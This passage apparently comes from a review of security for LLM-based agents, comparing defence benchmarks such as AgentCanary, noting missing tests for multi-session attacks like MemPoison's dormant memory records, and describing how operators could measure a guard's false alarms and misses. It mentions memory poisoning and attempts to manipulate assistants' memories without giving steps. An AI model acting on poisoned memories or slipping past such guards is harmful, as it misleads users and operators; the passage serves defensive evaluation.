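Two defences for single agents had only small effects in a more realistic setting. *AgentCanary* (2026) tests agents in working software environments and combines safety and task completion into an overall score. An agent using the model GLM-5 scored 61.6 without a defence, 62.8 with SecureClaw and 64.1 with ClawKeeper. This suggests that large gains on a narrow test may shrink when researchers measure several kinds of attack and ordinary usefulness together. The result doesn't show that G-Safeguard or BlindGuard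 would have as little effect, because those group guards differ from the defences tested here.

Tests also differ from deployment in how much time they cover. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which covers papers up to April 2026, found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. MemPoison's dormant records come closer to such a test, but deployed agents may keep memories for months while their users, tools and tasks change.

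Evidence from deployed systems is scarce. Microsoft's count of attempts to manipulate assistants' memories shows that companies try such attacks, but not how often a defence stops them. The survey's search also left out most vendor advisories and reports from security teams, where such evidence is most likely to appear. Yang and colleagues caution that a failure in a benchmark doesn't show that the same failure is common in practice.

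The detection rates published for G-Safeguard, BlindGuard, XG-Guard and INFA-Guard come from benchmarks or simulations. An operator can measure how often a guard raises false alarms by running it on real traffic for a few weeks without letting it block anything, and having people review what it flags. Measuring how many attacks it misses is harder, because real attacks may be rare and people may not notice the ones that succeed. The operator would need to plant test attacks in a copy of the system to measure this, and keep changing them as the guard improves.
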